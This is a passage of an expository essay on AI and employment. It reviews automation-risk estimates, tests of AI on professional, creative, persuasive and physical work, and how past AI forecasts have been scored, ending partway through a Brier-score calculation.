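In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known estimate of how many jobs computers could take. *The Future of Employment* put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne were estimating what would become technically possible, and did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate. Newspapers nevertheless often reported the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

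At a workshop in Oxford, machine-learning researchers looked at descriptions of 70 occupations and decided whether computers could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then took nine ratings of every occupation from a Department of Labor database. The ratings measured how much an occupation required the abilities they expected to be hardest to automate, such as originality, negotiation, caring for others and finger dexterity. A statistical program learned how the ratings related to the 70 judgments, and used that to estimate the probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70 percent as high risk.

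The method extends expert opinion to more jobs and uses no data on actual automation. If the researchers at the workshop misjudged which abilities would remain difficult for computers, the program repeated that error across all 702 occupations.

So far the ranking has a mixed record. Telemarketers got a 99 percent probability of automation, and their number fell by about two-thirds over the next decade. Bookkeeping clerks got 98 percent, and their number fell by roughly a tenth between 2012 and 2024. But accountants and paralegals each got 94 percent, and over the same years accounting jobs grew by 24 percent and paralegal jobs by 36 percent. Lawyers got 3.5 percent, and their number grew by 14 percent, a little less than total employment.

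In a 2021 OECD study of 21 countries, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez found that employment grew between 2012 and 2019 even in the occupations at highest risk of automation, by 6 percent, compared with 18 percent in those at lowest risk. They used a later risk measure that builds on Frey and Osborne's, so this is not an exact test of the 2013 estimates. The result suggests that such rankings are of some use in predicting which jobs will grow slowly.

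The figure of 47 percent is probably much too high an estimate for whole jobs. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used surveys of individual workers about their tasks and found that only about 9 percent of American jobs consisted mostly of tasks that computers could take over. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations also explained things to customers or worked in teams, which illustrates Pink's distinction between a function and a job.

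Growing employment does not refute Frey and Osborne's claim, though, because the claim was about what computers would be able to do. When the first decade of their forecast ended in 2023, computers could not do everything an accountant does. The second decade runs until 2033, and machines have improved at professional work much faster since 2023 than before.

### Tests of professional work

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test based on work from 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the American economy, including lawyers, accountants and financial analysts. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied any files needed. A task might be to produce a legal brief or a spreadsheet analysis, and typically took a professional about a day. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's answer with a professional's without knowing which was which.

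The experts rated answers from the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's in about 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A professional would win or tie at least half the time against an equally skilled one, so the first result was slightly below the professional level and the later ones were well above it.

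OpenAI designed GDPval and reported its own models' scores, so the results call for some caution. A bigger limitation is that every task comes with clear instructions and all the relevant documents. An accountant often has to discover that a document is missing, ask the client for it and decide whether to believe the answer. GDPval shows that models can do many of the separate tasks in these jobs at a professional level, but not that a firm could give a model the whole job.

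In a second test from the same autumn, Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5 percent of them, though newer models do better. The projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and the finished product had to be something a client would accept. Many also involved video, architecture and product design, so the gap between the two results reflects the kind of work as well as its length.

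### The gap among young workers

If AI is taking over professional tasks, employers might first stop hiring beginners, who tend to be given the simplest parts of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this in records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. Their sample follows the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

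In the two most exposed groups, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 percent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022, but they had 89:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

This is the 19 percent gap that made headlines in August 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier by the same measure. Part of the gap comes from growth elsewhere, and most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer beginners, not from people leaving, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job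 losses.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it as a helper. Jobs for young people also declined in work that relies on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. That resembles Pink's warning about work that people can reduce to rules, although much codified knowledge, such as case law, takes judgment to apply.

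Payroll records show accurately who works where, and there are enough of them to track a narrow age group month by month. But they don't show why a firm hired fewer beginners, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not estimating the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample has too many large firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

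### Remote work as the rival explanation

The jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranked occupations by how much AI can help with them and by how easily they can be done remotely, and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, while electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that looks only at AI may therefore be measuring the effects of remote work.

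Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners. They learn by watching experienced colleagues and asking them questions, and managers find it harder to supervise people at home. Remote firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. By 2025, that share had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations well above average on either measure than in those well below. When they included both measures in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

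A joint calculation of this kind relies on occupations that rank high for exposure to AI but lower for exposure to remote work, or the reverse, and there are not many of those because the two measures have a correlation of 0.77. It could also go wrong if researchers measure exposure to AI less accurately than exposure to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and concluded that they would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. They also found that firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer beginners, which is better evidence than a guess about which jobs could be remote.

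The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Something else must therefore have started the decline, though AI could still have prolonged it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to the objection by controlling for remote work, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler gave them, and the gap remained. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because one measures how many young people work in exposed jobs and the other measures the junior share of new hires. If a firm halves its hiring at every level, the number of young employees may drop while the junior share of new hires stays the same.

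Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025, before the latest ADP figures. The gap in the ADP data widened by another four points between mid-2025 and mid-2026, years after most offices had settled into remote arrangements. Firms may still be adjusting to remote work, but that explanation becomes less convincing the longer the gap grows. Remote work probably accounts for much of the early decline, and AI for more of the recent decline, though neither study can determine each one's share of the total.

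### Unemployment among new graduates

A shortage of entry-level jobs should eventually raise unemployment among graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because that is when new graduates look for their first jobs, and they thought 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for the effect to be visible.

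Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among young graduates. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) gives the rate as 7.3 percent for graduates aged 22 to 25 who were not continuing their studies, compared with 6.3 to 7.8 percent in earlier summers since 2022. The trend was not significantly worse than for graduates in their thirties and forties or for young people without degrees. Because some discouraged graduates stop looking for work, Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not searching. That added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

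The comparison with other groups controls for anything that affects the whole economy, such as a recession. But unemployment is an imprecise measure of what happens to careers, because a graduate who hoped to become a financial analyst and took a job in a hotel counts as employed. In the payroll data, young people's employment rose in the less exposed occupations as it fell in the exposed ones, as would happen if many of them had settled for different work. A survey with a limited number of recent graduates can also miss an effect of about a percentage point.

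Fairlie and Wu found some link between unemployment and the availability of remote work in an occupation. They warned that the classes of 2027 and later could be affected more than the class of 2026 if firms keep increasing their use of AI.

A more direct approach would be to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. According to Infobae, the economist Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago has observed that the companies spending most on AI subscriptions are also the ones hiring most. But a company that is growing for other reasons tends to buy more software and hire more people, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. To isolate AI's effect on hiring, researchers would need to spend several years following firms that got access to AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, as the programmers did in the randomized trials.

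## The abilities that were supposed to stay human

Pink advised people in analytic professions to "go right," toward abilities that computers could not match. His forecast therefore implied that machines would take over analysis first, while synthesis, empathy and art would stay with people.

Pink grouped the abilities he considered safe under two headings. "High concept" covered creating beauty, detecting patterns and opportunities, telling a good story and inventing things nobody knew they were missing. "High touch" covered empathizing, understanding the subtleties of human interaction, and finding joy and purpose. He reassured readers that everybody had these abilities, because people on the savanna were telling stories and showing empathy long before spreadsheets existed.

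Other writers had already tried to say what computers could not do, and they drew the boundary in different places.

### Dreyfus and the problem of context

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He opened the paper with Simon's 1957 predictions and observed that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon and Newell's chess program in 1960.

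Dreyfus argued that people process information in three ways that no program could copy. They stay vaguely aware of many things at once, so a chess player can notice a promising part of the board without working through every move. They see which features of a problem are essential. They also tolerate ambiguity, making an idea only as precise as the situation requires.

He then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on these abilities.

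| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Association, where context is irrelevant | word-by-word translation, trial and error in a maze | success |
| Simple formal systems | tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | success |
| Complex formal systems | chess, Go, difficult proofs | a little progress |
| Activities without formal rules | riddles, ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | none |

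He used chess to explain why he thought context was so hard. A good player has to judge whether a piece is in danger, and that depends on the rest of the position. If a programmer gives "danger" a fixed definition, the program plays crudely. If the definition must cover every consequence, however indirect, the program gets stuck in a loop and never moves. A person avoids both problems by adjusting the definition as needed.

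In the short run Dreyfus was right. Simon's deadlines passed unmet, and the expert systems of the 1980s ran into trouble partly because their rules left out much of what specialists knew. But Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near" for digital computers in general, though his evidence was about programs whose rules people had written. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, disputed this conclusion in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objecting that being unable to imagine how an algorithm would work is no reason to believe that none exists. In 1967 Papert also arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and an MIT program, which the program won.

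In his classification, Dreyfus noted that people use well-chosen examples to learn the activities that have no formal rules. Computers with ordinary digital chips eventually learned them from examples too. Dreyfus thought that Shannon, in his 1961 remarks, had recognized that no digital machine could cope with ambiguity, but in the passage Dreyfus quoted, Shannon asked only for a computer organized differently. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted two schools of AI research, one that used logic to solve problems and one that used statistics to learn. The second school developed the systems that could do what Hubert had thought digital computers could not.

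### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Other researchers had noticed this too, but people now call it Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at both, and people do them without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are bad at it, so a machine does not need to be very good to beat them.

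This reverses part of the popular ranking, because a janitor's work becomes harder to automate than an accountant's. It also gives Pink some support, since judging what other people feel and want is an old skill too.

The paradox described the twentieth century well, but computers have since improved faster at perception than at movement. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace program judged whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35 percent accuracy on a standard test, compared with about 97.5 percent for people. Computers therefore roughly matched people at recognizing faces, at least on that test, twelve years before AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If older skills were always harder to automate, the theorem would have come first, because people recognized faces long before they did mathematics.

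Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that Moravec's paradox mostly reflects which problems researchers choose. They rarely work on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the remaining examples make it look as if whatever is hard for one is easy for the other. His argument is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which task computers will master next. But it doesn't explain why decades of well-funded work on robots produced so little, and Moravec correctly identified the more difficult half of the field.

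### A left turn against traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had helped develop the task model of 2003, identified two kinds of well-paid work that computers would make more valuable. The first was "expert thinking," which means solving problems that have no routine solution. The second was "complex communication," which includes persuading, explaining and conveying a particular interpretation of the facts.

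Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, ranked tasks by how hard they were to program. Issuing a boarding pass was easy because programmers could write down the rules. Predicting whether a borrower would default was harder, but a computer could estimate a rule from past loans. Writing a legal brief and driving a truck through a left turn against traffic were hardest because nobody could state any rules for them. The driver has to combine what he sees and hears from the street with what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel.

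As in the task model, Levy and Murnane hedged, here with the words "at least today." But they also expected expert thinking and complex communication to matter even more in the future. They underestimated how capable neural networks would become.

In March 2004 the US military held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about 7 of the 142 miles. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes how Waymo's cars practice turning left without a green arrow, which requires finding a gap in traffic that may come from both directions. A 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, the cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at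 intersections than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo was judging its own cars, in cities it had chosen and mapped, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

The table gives approximate dates for some of the tasks that Dreyfus or Levy and Murnane put beyond computers, or nearly so.

| Task | Claim | When a machine did it | How long the claim held | What worked |
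|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship chess | 1965 | 1997 | 32 years | fast search with hand-tuned knowledge |
| Riddle-like quiz clues | 1965 | 2011, IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 46 years | statistics learned from old clues and a large library of text |
| Championship Go | 1965 | 2016 | 51 years | neural networks combined with search |
| Left turn against traffic | 2004 | 2020 | 16 years | neural networks, laser sensors and detailed maps |
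| Professional legal writing | 2004 | 2025, in tests with clear instructions | 21 years | large language models |

All of these except chess involved learning from examples. Dreyfus's claims lasted much longer, mainly because he made them when computers were too slow and had too little data for the method to work.

### Pink's concession

Pink's list is harder to date because he described broad talents, but one item was a plain mistake. He expected the economy to reward "pattern recognizers," but neural networks work by finding patterns in data, such as mammograms, Go positions and paired sentences. Computers were already detecting credit card fraud this way when his book appeared. He may have meant the ability to spot a new trend or business opportunity, which machines did much less well, but he did not say so.

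In Sid Lee's 2023 interview *Why author Daniel H. Pink thinks right-brainers will rule the world*, Pink conceded that AI had advanced "far faster" than he or almost anyone had expected. He recalled writing in his book that software could barely recognize faces, let alone the emotions on them. He said that machines could now do both reasonably well and that language models could write "passable poetry and music."

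He still thought the book's broad outline was right, and he called the ability to tell a moving story "a superpower." In the original article he had told people to do something computers couldn't do faster, but in the interview he said they should use abilities that "augment machine intelligence rather than compete with it," which would be sound advice even if no ability were safe from computers.

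### Empathy in writing

In January 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova, Michael Inzlicht and a colleague at the University of Toronto published four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a reply written by either a person or GPT-4, and rated how compassionate the replies were. In one experiment the human writers were trained crisis-line responders. On average, participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, and they preferred them about two-thirds of the time. They still favored the AI's replies when told who had written each one.

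The raters were judging single replies to other people's troubles. A crisis worker also has to notice what a caller isn't saying, stay with the person for an hour and decide whether to send help. The experiments show that machines can write compassionate sentences, which is one part of Pink's "high touch," but not that a machine cares about anyone or that people in distress do better when a machine replies to them.

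### Fiction and music

A 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested AI against writers from leading American graduate programs. The writers and several language models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared them without knowing which were which. When the models worked only from instructions and samples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, modestly for quality and strongly for closeness to the author's style.

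The extra training and writing cost about $81 per author. The training seems to have worked by removing clichés and other habits that make AI prose easy to recognize. But imitating a famous author for a page is much easier than planning a novel, and the machine could imitate the style only because somebody had already invented it.

In one test of originality, people name ten words that are as unrelated in meaning as possible, and a computer scores how far apart the meanings are. A comparison of language models with 100,000 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, found that the best models scored above the average person but not above the average of the more creative half. The models were already old by then, and listing unrelated words is only a small part of making art.

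Simon's third prediction in 1957 set a higher standard. He said that within ten years a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value." Nothing computers wrote by November 1967 came close. The first serious candidate was a program by the composer David Cope. It cut existing works, such as Bach's chorales, into small fragments and recorded which notes each fragment led to. It then built new pieces from fragments that fit together, while copying larger patterns of tension and repetition.

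In 1997 a pianist at the University of Oregon played a piece by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by a music professor imitating Bach. The audience took the program's piece for the real Bach and the professor's for the computer's. The result disturbed Douglas Hofstadter, who had written in 1979 that a program would have to live and struggle in the world before it could compose like Bach or Chopin.

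If mistaking a program's piece for Bach counts as critical acceptance, Simon's music prediction came true thirty years late, in the same year as his chess prediction. But that is not quite the same as critics accepting the piece as good, and the program took its style from Bach. Read strictly, the prediction is still unsettled, because critics have not agreed that any computer's music has considerable value of its own. Ordinary listeners can no longer tell by ear whether music is AI-made. In a November 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three songs and tried to say which were AI-made. Only 3 percent got all three right, and random guessing would have produced 12.5 percent.

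### Persuasion

Pink named convincing a jury as a legal skill that nobody could digitize. No one has tried AI on a jury, but the evidence on persuasion by text is now very good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except the random members of the public, who could win £10.

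| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the control, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. For the coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have said at each point. They then made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation but showed no statistically significant gain in persuasiveness.

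The AI's method was surprisingly left-brained. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of more factual claims from that of longer, faster messages, because the limit changed all three.

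In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is some evidence against the idea that storytelling is exceptionally persuasive, at least in a policy debate with a stranger.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or with a fundraiser from a company that had collected for Save the Children for years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic than the fundraisers.

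Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. There was no lasting difference in donations. The fundraisers had to type, although they normally rely on voice and presence. The researchers did not test politicians, salespeople or negotiators, or anyone persuading a friend.

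### Robots and physical work

One of Levy and Murnane's examples has held up better than the others. They wrote that computers could play good chess in 1964, but that forty years later nobody had programmed a machine to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl of fruit, which a four-year-old can do.

Robots can now do some simple chores and factory work. In 2022 Google tested a robot that used a language model to plan chores in a mock kitchen, such as fetching a snack or a drink. It completed about three-quarters of 101 requests. Factory work is easier for robots because the surroundings stay the same. The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanlike robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

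Homes are much harder for robots. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, a $20,000 household robot from the company 1X. It took more than a minute to bring her a bottle of water from a refrigerator ten feet away, and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person wearing a headset controlled the robot and made every decision, but it was still far slower than a child, so much of the difficulty must have been in the hands, the sense of touch and the controls. Robots have been improving quickly, and newer ones may be faster.

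Robots also have much less data to learn from. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person some 80,000 years to read without a break. In November 2025, the company Generalist described one of the largest collections of robot movements, which contained 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of data. People have been writing for millennia, but hardly anyone has recorded what their fingers feel when they fold a shirt. The supply of data explains the order in which computers gained human abilities at least as well as evolution does, since photographs and text were both plentiful.

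Even in driving, people still do some of the small physical jobs, although computers can now make difficult turns. *RoboTruckers* (2021), a draft chapter about the trucking industry, lists what drivers do besides drive: secure the load, keep food cold, inspect the truck twice a day, make repairs and talk to customers. It predicts that these tasks will be automated much later than highway driving. In early 2026 Waymo was paying delivery workers in Atlanta to close the doors of its driverless taxis, because the cars could not leave if a passenger had left a door open.

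### Wanting a person

Pink's argument about abundance is a better defense of his forecast than the claim that machines can't do right-brain work. If AI makes adequate songs and kind messages almost free, people may pay more for those made by a person. Chess professionals already earn their living because people value games played by humans.

The evidence for such a preference is fairly strong. In nine experiments with 6,282 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues had an AI write supportive replies and told some participants that a person had written them. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. When they wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose to hear from a human. The Toronto experiments are compatible with this result, because people can rate a reply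 lower when it is labeled as AI and still prefer it to a less skillful human reply.

The evidence from music is similar but less clear. Deezer said in late 2025 that about a third of the songs it received each day were entirely AI-made, but that they accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening. Deezer keeps such songs out of its recommendations, so listeners had little chance to choose them.

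A preference for people protects work only if customers can tell who did it and will pay more for a person's work. Few buyers know who wrote an advertisement or the music in a shop, and many would not care. Personal care is safer because the caregiver is present and the work is also physical. Simon predicted in 1960 that a growing share of people would work in face-to-face services, and Levy and Murnane judged him largely right. The United States had about 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in 2024, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to grow by 17 percent in ten years. But their median pay was about $34,900, well below the $49,500 for all workers. Pink's forecast that high-touch abilities would decide who got ahead has not come true for these aides, the largest group of people paid to use those abilities.

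## What scoring whole sets of forecasts shows

Simon's ten-year forecast for chess and Hinton's five-year forecast for radiology are famous partly because they were wrong. People repeat forecasts that are bold, come from somebody important and later look foolish. They rarely repeat cautious ones, and most researchers never publish a date at all. Famous forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how well forecasters do in general. A better method is to score every forecast from a defined group by the same rule.

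### What the famous quotations leave out

Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many early predictions for his 2016 review and found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that a machine able to take over scientific research would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell.

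The most extreme quotation of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years." Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

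Darrach made so many errors that his article is weak evidence of what Minsky said. Still, Minsky had an obvious reason to deny the remark, and he had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation".

More careful forecasts from the same years are much less well known. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected that people and computers, once they had learned to work as partners, would do so for perhaps 15 years, but added that the period "may be 10 or 500."

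Collections of published forecasts have a similar bias. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three sources. The earliest AI scientists made five of them, and a close group of futurists who had known one another since the 1990s made 18. The other 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People who read the same mailing lists influence one another, so 18 forecasts from such a group contain less information than 18 independent ones.

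### Polls of researchers since 1972

A poll also reaches people who would never have published a forecast. In the earliest one Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

- 27 percent said within 20 years.
- 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years.
- 42 percent said in more than 50 years.

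*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives different percentages for the same poll, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, the shares are nearly the same.

The first group was clearly wrong by 1992. Few researchers would say such a machine existed even in 2022, so nearly three in five of those polled were too optimistic. But the largest group chose the most distant date offered, just as the period of greatest optimism was ending. They were more cautious than Simon's and Minsky's forecasts from the 1960s would suggest.

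By 2006 many researchers had become very pessimistic. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent chose more than 50 years, and another 41 percent chose never. When Müller and Bostrom polled 170 experts in 2012 and 2013, they asked about an easier target, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer gave an even chance of this by 2040. Because the questions differed, we can't tell from the two polls how many people had changed their minds.

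### Ninety-five dated predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had passed followed the same pattern as those whose dates were still in the future.

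Experts disagreed among themselves by decades, about as much as non-experts did. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. These are published predictions, so they have the bias that Muehlhauser described, and the clustering around 20 years may partly reflect who chose to publish. But if experts had known something that other people didn't, their dates should at least have been closer together.

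Research on expert judgment helps explain this. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters work under these conditions, but someone who predicts human-level AI makes one forecast and may wait decades for the result.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between progress that comes from steady effort and progress that needs a new idea. Engineers have forecast the first kind fairly well, including increases in the speed of computer chips. It is much harder to predict when the second kind will happen, and their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Chess ratings rose mostly through steady effort.

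### An audit of Ray Kurzweil

Scoring all of one person's forecasts is another way to avoid picking out the best or worst. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues broke his description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and judged as many as they could, so those who stopped early did not all skip the same ones. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

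The volunteers made 531 judgments:

| Judgment | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Kurzweil was therefore right, or roughly right, about 42 percent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. That is a matter of opinion, since nobody scored a rival forecaster's list for the same year. Kurzweil rated himself much higher, with 102 correct out of 108 (94 percent) in one review and 127 out of 147 (86 percent) in another.

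The gap between 42 and 94 percent is a reason to be wary of any forecaster who grades his own work. The audit is also limited, because it mostly catches predictions that things would happen sooner than they did. Kurzweil got no credit if something he said would be common in 2009 became common in 2015, but he got full credit if it had already been common in 2003.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

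The best set of AI forecasts to score comes from a spring 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, because it covered many specific tasks and its first deadlines have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording and results for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent answered questions about four randomly chosen tasks.

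The researchers estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

The form of the question changed the answers. When the first group was asked how long it would take to reach an even chance of a computer composing a US Top 40 song, the median answer was ten years. When the second group was asked how likely this was within ten years, they put the chance at only 27.5 percent. Some answers were also inconsistent. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but they expected it to take 122 years for machines to be able to do every occupation. Machines that can do every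 task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later. These forecasts are therefore rough impressions, and a difference of a few years between two of them means little.

### Working out the score

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the answers in February 2023. He used the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year, because a task counted as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year. He judged that AI could do ten of the 32 tasks, and estimated from the forecasts that the researchers had expected about nine.

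The researchers could have been right about the total and still wrong about which tasks. The Brier score reflects both kinds of error. It is the average, over all the tasks, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

For example, the researchers gave a 10 percent chance that a program could write good Python code for simple algorithms within three years, and a 50 percent chance within ten. The deadline fell between the two, and Levermore always rounded down, so he counted the forecast as 10 percent. Programs could do it by 2023, so the score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. The researchers also gave a 50 percent chance that a program would beat the best players at the video game StarCraft 2 within five years. No program did, so the score is (0.5 − 0)², or 0.25.

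Applying the same rule to the whole list gives:

- 18 tasks at 10 percent that AI could not do: 18 × 0.01 = 0.18
- 6 tasks at 10 percent that it could do: 6 × 0.81 = 4.86
- 7 tasks at 50 percent, whatever happened: 7 × 0.25 = 1.75
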